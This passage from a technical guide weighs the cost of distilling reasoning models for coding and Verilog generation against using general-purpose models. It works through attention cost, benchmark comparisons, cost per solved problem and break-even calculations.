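The simple formula leaves out attention, the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones. To do this work, a model stores data about every earlier token in a cache and reads the cache each time it writes another. The total cost of this reading grows roughly with the square of the answer's length:

$$\text{cost} \approx 2PL + kL^2$$

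Here P is the number of parameters, L is the number of tokens written, and k depends on the model's cache and the hardware. The formula leaves out processing the prompt.

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second term dominates long reasoning when a data centre serves many users at once. The users share the work of reading the model's parameters, but each answer has its own cache. Small models lose much of their advantage because their caches are large for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B needs 4.5 gigabytes of cache, while Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, needs only 8.

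By the simple formula, the 8-billion-parameter model's 11,000 tokens in the earlier comparison take about 1.4 times as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter model's 1,900. But the smaller model reads about 19 times as much data from the cache (4.5 × 11² divided by 8 × 1.9²). The overall ratio lies somewhere between the two and depends on the hardware. In a similar example from Sadhukhan and colleagues, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model are equivalent to about 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter model by the simple formula, but to only about 9,000 once attention dominates.

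They also tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, varying the maximum answer length and comparing accuracy at equal compute. The 14-billion-parameter model was almost always the best choice, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model consistently did poorly. This is the closest available test on code, and it suggests that a team should choose a larger student before using very long traces. Because every model in the test reasons, the results don't suggest that a team should give up reasoning.

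The best model size depends on the model's design. Among DeepSeek's distilled Qwen students, the 7-billion-parameter model was usually the best choice on mathematics problems because its cache is unusually small. Small models may also be the better choice when reading the parameters is the main bottleneck, as it can be on a local machine with one user. Software that reads only the most relevant part of the cache also makes long traces from small models more practical.

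Evidence from mathematics and science is more favourable to small reasoning models. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, compared 19 open models and found that some with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models with more than 30 billion while using less computation. Their estimates include the arithmetic of attention but not the time spent reading the cache. The models also came from different developers and years, so some of the small ones may have matched larger ones because they were better trained. Boizard and colleagues trained all their student models in the same way, which avoids this problem, and their results were less favourable to small reasoning models.

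### Running the missing experiment

A team can make this comparison on its own code with a teacher whose reasoning can be turned on and off. The teacher answers the same problems in both modes, and the team then trains a small student on the reasoning traces and a larger one from the same family on the direct answers. The direct answers should keep any brief explanation the teacher writes, as they did in the controlled study. In *Compress-Distill*, students trained on bare answers often failed to stop or answered in two tokens.

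The ratio of the two students' average output lengths gives a first estimate of how much larger the short-answer student can be for the same compute. If a 7-billion-parameter reasoning student writes six times as many tokens, it should be compared with a short-answer student of about 42 billion parameters. The team should then measure processor time per problem at its normal number of simultaneous users, because this includes the attention computation that the token ratio leaves out. It should report results separately for routine and difficult tasks, since the better choice may differ between them.

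## Comparing the result with a general-purpose model

A distilled student can beat the model it started from and still be a poor investment. The team could have used a general-purpose model without training anything, and a better or cheaper one may be available by the time the student is ready.

### Setting up a fair test

The distilled model should be compared with the cheapest general-purpose model available today that does the job well enough. A team that chooses the comparison model at the start of a long project may end up outperforming one that nobody would still use. Published comparisons often have this problem. In *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 102 papers on generating code in Verilog, the circuit-description language, and counted 383 uses of models with no special Verilog training. OpenAI's GPT series accounted for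 149 of these, often older versions such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Claude and Gemini together accounted for 24.

Both models should work on the same problems, preferably ones newer than either model's training data, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026), another paper on circuit code, is a good example. Its system has no access to the official tests, which only score the final answer. In a comparison with another system, each may write up to three extra candidates per task. The reported cost covers every model call, including calls to write tests or choose between candidates.

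The measure to compare is the cost per solved problem:

$$c = \frac{\text{mean tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{pass@1}}$$

The cost per correct answer is the number of tokens per correct answer multiplied by the price per token. Token prices can differ greatly even between models that write equally long answers.

### Contest problems in 2026

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested two open-weight general-purpose models on all 1,055 problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench. The last column combines the results and hosting prices listed in the paper.

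| Model | Solved (%) | Mean reasoning tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 10,666 | $0.18 | 0.22 cents |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87 | 22,837 | $1.56 | 4.1 cents |

The costs exclude the prompt and the final program, which would add only a few percent. The two models are almost equally accurate, but Qwen3.5-27B costs about 19 times as much per solved problem because it writes twice as many tokens at nearly nine times the price per token. Whether a student looks worth its cost could therefore depend on which of these models it is compared with.

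The scores apply to problems given alone in a fresh conversation. When Rodionov and colleagues placed an unrelated exchange before each problem, both models reasoned for only about 6,200 tokens, and their scores fell to 83 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 81 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. When they put two problems in one message, gpt-oss-120b solved 86 percent of the second problems but only 51 percent of the first. If users will work in long conversations, the team should test both the student and the general-purpose model in long conversations too.

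### Why 2025 scores can't be subtracted from these

The largest student trained on OpenCodeReasoning scored 61.7 percent on LiveCodeBench in 2025, and gpt-oss-120b has now scored 89 percent. These scores do not establish that the general-purpose model is 27 points better.

The student's score covers 279 problems from August 2024 to February 2025, while the newer scores cover the whole collection. The dates of the problems alone can change a score substantially. The OpenThoughts student, for example, scored 13 points lower on newer problems than on older ones. The token limits also differed, at about 31,000 for the OpenCodeReasoning student and 100,000 for gpt-oss-120b. The general-purpose models' training data may also have included some of the problems. This is a particular concern for Qwen3.5-27B, which came out in February 2026, long after people had published solutions to the older problems.

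The general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, is probably well ahead of the student, but the two scores don't prove it because they come from different sets of problems. At 89 percent, gpt-oss-120b missed about 116 of its 1,055 problems. If the student's 279 problems are all in that collection and include every miss, gpt-oss-120b would have scored 58 percent on them, less than the student. That is very unlikely, and a team can check by running gpt-oss-120b on the 279 problems. Eight attempts at each would cost about $4 at the listed price.

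### Verilog, the strongest case for specialising

Companies keep most of their circuit designs secret, so general-purpose models have had far less Verilog than Python to learn from. Unlike ordinary programs, circuits have parts that all work at once and signals that must arrive on time. Specialised training should therefore help more with Verilog than with contest problems. CodeV-R1, for example, beat its teacher on one of two families of Verilog tests.

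For *ScaleRTL*, Deng, Tsai and colleagues (2025) made the largest investment. They had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning traces averaging 56,000 tokens for 62,000 circuit problems, then trained DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on them for five passes. At the prices assumed earlier for other runs, the traces would cost about $7,000 and the training about $30,000.

The main results leave out the strongest general-purpose models because those models may have seen the benchmarks in training. An appendix includes them.

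| Model | VerilogEval, Machine (%) | VerilogEval, Human (%) | RTLLM v1.1, five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRTL | 80.0 | 76.3 | 75.4 |
| ScaleRTL with retries | 83.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 54.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.4 | 73.7 | 44.8 |

On the human-written VerilogEval problems, ScaleRTL takes a narrow lead only with retries, which give it an unfair advantage. The software runs the official tests on each answer. If the answer fails, the software adds a prompt stating that the reasoning must be wrong and has the model continue, up to two more times. The general-purpose models received no such help. The retry prompt also includes coding rules that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote after reading benchmark problems.

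The large lead on RTLLM is doubtful for another reason. The table lists DeepSeek-R1 at 56.7 percent with five attempts, but Zhu and colleagues measured 64.8 percent with one. Five attempts can't do worse than one under the same conditions, so the general-purpose scores may come from single attempts. If they do, ScaleRTL's single-attempt score of 55.5 percent puts it about level with DeepSeek-R1 instead of 19 points ahead.

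The concern about benchmark exposure is reasonable, but it partly applies to ScaleRTL too. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is one of the models Deng and colleagues left out of the main results. They removed training code that closely matched the benchmark solutions, but they also discarded code that differed too much from the benchmarks in general, so the student trained on code chosen to resemble its tests.

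In *VeriThoughts*, Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025) spent far less. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 examples that included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took 7 to 14 hours on eight A100 processors, or roughly $110 to $220 at $2 per GPU-hour. They also built a benchmark of 291 problems in which software tries to prove that the student's circuit matches the original, a stricter check than running tests.

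| Model | VeriThoughts benchmark (%) | VerilogEval, Human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriThoughts-14B | 78.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, its starting model | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 28.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92.6 | 74.4 |

Training more than doubled the starting model's score on the new benchmark. But Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model of the same size released a month before the paper, scored 9 points higher with no Verilog training, so a team could have got a better score by using it and skipping the project.

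VeriThoughts-14B beat Qwen3-14B on VerilogEval, but the test limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often need several times as many, so Qwen3-14B probably reached the limit before finishing many problems. The VeriThoughts researchers allowed 16,384 tokens on their own benchmark, where Qwen3-14B did much better.

In *LLM4RTL*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used stronger models to correct a short-answer model's training data, without adding reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3 checked 222,000 existing examples and rewrote the answers to about 76,000 that it marked as wrong. GPT-5 then rewrote the 7,000 or so that still had syntax errors. This cost about $300 and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the human-written VerilogEval problems from 49.5 to 52.8 percent.

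Adding small programs that read truth tables and waveforms and pass the logic to the model then raised the score to 60.0 percent without further training. Regenerating answers that had syntax errors raised it to 60.8 percent, about level with the 60.2 percent scored by GPT-4o, which was two years old when the paper appeared in June 2026.

The paper also compares the system with GPT-5 on ten circuit problems, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5 succeeded in 158 of the 200 attempts, the small model with its tools in 145, and the small model alone in 24. On the seven problems that the tools were designed for, the small model with its tools succeeded in 129 of 140 attempts and GPT-5 in 109. A fair test would give both models the tools, since GPT-5 could use them too.

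### What general-purpose models score on Verilog now

*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee et al., 2026) provides the best direct comparison, testing 18 models on the same problems with 20 attempts at each. Four of the five researchers had also worked on *VeriThoughts*, so they had no obvious reason to make its models look bad. The table gives pass@1 with each benchmark's own prompt.

| Model | Type | VeriThoughts benchmark (%) | VerilogEval v2 (%) |
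|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general-purpose | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | general-purpose | 90.2 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | general-purpose | 86.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | general-purpose | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| VeriThoughts-7B | specialised | 76.4 | 42.5 |
| VeriThoughts-14B | specialised | 74.9 | 38.1 |
| VeriReason-7B | specialised | 59.1 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1 nano, the cheapest commercial model in the study, beat all three specialised models on both benchmarks. VeriThoughts-14B scored 11 points lower on VerilogEval v2 than Qwen2.5-14B, the model it started from. That conflicts with the 13-point gain that Yubeaton and colleagues found on the first version of VerilogEval. The two versions use different prompts, and a specialised model may depend heavily on the form of the question.

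A distilled model's score can depend on how the prompt asks for the answer. When Collini and colleagues asked for answers in a fixed structure, VeriThoughts-7B's score on VerilogEval v2 fell from 42.5 to 21.5 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 91 percent. A team that adds its own instructions to every prompt should include them when testing the distilled model.

Other results from 2026 also place general-purpose models above most specialised ones. In *From Natural Language to Silicon*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in March on 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 87.6 percent, GPT-5.4 85.6 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 82.7 percent. These scores include up to two repairs after a failed simulation, the same kind of help that ScaleRTL received. Repair fixed about a third of the failing Verilog designs, which implies an average first-attempt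 score of about 78 percent across the three models.

VerilogEval is now too easy to separate the best systems. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reports that a group of agents built on Claude 4.6 models averaged 97.2 percent on the benchmark's human-written problems. The solutions average 16 lines, whereas real chips have many interacting parts. The same paper quotes a score of 30.7 percent for a single Claude Opus model on ChipBench, a harder benchmark.

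Specialised models seem to compare better with general-purpose models on RTLLM. *VHDLSuite* (2026) reports 55.2 percent for GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 53.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while CodeV-R1 had scored 68.0 percent on version 2 of the benchmark. But about 28 percent of the general-purpose models' RTLLM designs failed to compile, compared with 3 to 4 percent on VerilogEval. About three quarters of the designs that compiled passed. A general-purpose model that could run the compiler and correct its errors might therefore close much of the gap.

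The best recent evidence for specialising comes from *RTL-Interact* (October 2026). Its student models learn to work with chip-design tools, first from a teacher model's examples and then through reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 percent on RTLLM v2. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.7 percent on CVDP, a benchmark that covers writing, debugging and verifying circuits. That was 2.0 points higher than its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, which also had tools.

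CVDP is a more useful test than VerilogEval because it leaves more room for improvement. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) notes that even frontier models scored fairly low on it in March. But a 2-point lead is small, and DeepSeek has released newer models since V3.2. The same student also scored 77.2 percent on VerilogEval v2, well below Gemini 3 Flash's 90.7 percent. *RTL-Interact* shows that a student can outperform its teacher on chip-design work, but the team would still have to compare both with the best model available today.

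### When training pays for itself

Let F be everything the team spends before the student is ready, including the teacher's traces, training and staff time. If the student is cheaper per solved problem, the team recovers F after solving

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{general}} - c_{\text{student}}}$$

problems. If the student costs as much as the general-purpose model or more, the team never recovers it.

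Suppose a student model costs $6,000 to train, generates 13,000 tokens per problem at $0.20 per million, and solves 50 percent of the problems. Each solved problem then costs 0.52 cents in tokens. The table compares this hypothetical student with two hypothetical alternatives and the two models tested on LiveCodeBench.

| General-purpose model | Tokens per problem | Price per million | Solved (%) | Cost per solved problem | Break-even |
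|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 10,000 | $0.60 | 85 | 0.71 cents | 3.2 million solved problems |
| Invented, at half the price | 10,000 | $0.30 | 85 | 0.35 cents | never |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,666 | $0.18 | 89 | 0.22 cents | never |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22,837 | $1.56 | 87 | 4.1 cents | 168,000 solved problems |

In the first row, the student saves 0.19 cents per solved problem. To pay for itself, it has to solve 3.2 million problems, which means attempting about 6.5 million and would take three and a half years at 5,000 requests a day. The student could never pay for itself against gpt-oss-120b, even if it solved every problem, because each attempt costs 0.26 cents.

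The rule favors the student because it assigns no cost to unsolved problems. On 100 problems, the student costs 26 cents and solves 50, while the first hypothetical general-purpose model costs 60 cents and solves 85. The general-purpose model solves 35 more problems for an extra 34 cents, about one cent each. If a solved problem is worth more than a cent to the team, the general-purpose model is the better buy from the first day.

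A team with reliable tests could use both models, sending a problem to the general-purpose one only after the student fails. This would cost an average of 0.56 cents per problem, compared with 0.60 cents for the general-purpose model alone, and should solve at least as many problems. At a saving of 0.04 cents per problem, the team would need 15 million problems to recover $6,000.

The student's price also depends on how much of the time its GPUs are in use. At $2 per GPU-hour, a price of $0.20 per million tokens requires each GPU to generate 10 million tokens every hour. If a GPU is in use for only a tenth of the day, the price rises to $2 per million tokens and each solved problem costs 5.2 cents, more than with any of the general-purpose models in the table. Hosting companies avoid this by sharing GPUs among many customers.

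Labor costs and lower accuracy can offset the savings from cheap training. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) reports that training this general-purpose model for Verilog cost $56 on Google's chips and $119 on Nvidia's. With F at $119, the break-even point against the first invented rival falls to about 64,000 solved problems. But one week of an engineer's time at $60 an hour adds $2,400, about 20 times the cost of the $119 run. The two trained models scored 64 and 70 percent on VerilogEval v2, so they would also need to be much cheaper per attempt than Gemini 3 Flash to make up for solving fewer problems.

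### The effect of falling prices

The break-even rule assumes that prices stay the same until savings from using the student model cover the cost of training it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

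The student in the example loses its advantage after a much smaller fall, when the general-purpose model's price drops by just over a quarter, from $0.60 to $0.44 per million tokens. At Epoch AI's rate, that drop takes about six weeks. To recover $6,000 in that time, the team would have to solve about 156,000 problems a day.

This calculation is somewhat biased against the student. The Epoch AI figure tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, so a team benefits fully only if it keeps switching to newer models, and each switch takes some testing. The price of any one model may fall much more slowly. Better hardware and software also make the student cheaper to run, but to benefit from a better base model, the team has to repeat the training and pay F again.

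Distillation is also one reason general-purpose models get cheaper, as with the smaller Qwen3 models. A team that uses such a model gets some of the benefit of distillation, and the developer spreads the cost of distilling it over all its users.

It is safer to require the student model to recover its cost within a few months and to compare it with a new general-purpose model before each round of training. The team should also keep its test problems and scoring software, because they make each new comparison easier, whichever model performs better.

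### Reasons to specialise anyway

Privacy, rather than cost, may decide which model a team uses. Chip companies, for example, often can't send their designs to an outside service. Collini and colleagues recommend a large commercial model when the rules allow it. Otherwise, they recommend running the largest open-weight model that the team's hardware can hold, trying better prompts, and fine-tuning only if that isn't enough. Privacy is therefore a reason to run a model locally, but that model can be general-purpose. A team that distils for privacy also needs a local teacher, because it can't send confidential problems to an outside one.

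Distillation is easier to justify when the model has to run on hardware with little memory. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, not counting its cache, and one with 7 billion takes up 3.5. The smaller model can run on an ordinary laptop without a network connection. If no general-purpose model of that size is good enough, the team has to train its own.

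Speed is a weaker argument for reasoning distillation in particular. At 50 tokens a second, gpt-oss-120b would take about three and a half minutes to write its 10,666 tokens for a contest problem, and the student in the example would take more than four. A specialised short-answer model that writes 500 tokens would finish in 10 seconds. A team that needs quick replies should consider training without long traces, as Jin and colleagues did.

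Distilled models have the clearest technical opportunity to beat general-purpose models in rare languages. Fu and colleagues gave their three models the same 202 tasks in six hardware design languages. Their published percentages exclude designs that never reached simulation, which the table counts as failures.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
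| Verilog | 88 | 83 | 86 |
| VHDL | 65 | 70 | 50 |
| Chisel | 52 | 51 | 56 |
| Bluespec | 54 | 62 | 43 |
| PyMTL3 | 46 | 27 | 55 |
| C, converted to a circuit | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The models scored 13 to 56 points lower in VHDL, Chisel, Bluespec and PyMTL3 than in Verilog. Fu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to scarce training data, which a team could partly remedy by training on its own code. Scores for C were very low because the conversion tool produced circuits whose connections didn't fit the tests, even though the models usually wrote valid C. More training on C might therefore change little.

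A rare language also makes distillation harder, because the teacher has seen little of it too. Test filters and reinforcement learning can make up for some of this. The models in this experiment received no worked examples in their prompts, so before collecting traces, a team should give a general-purpose model a few examples, the relevant parts of the language manual and access to the compiler. This takes a few days, and the same prompts will improve the teacher if the team still decides to train a student.
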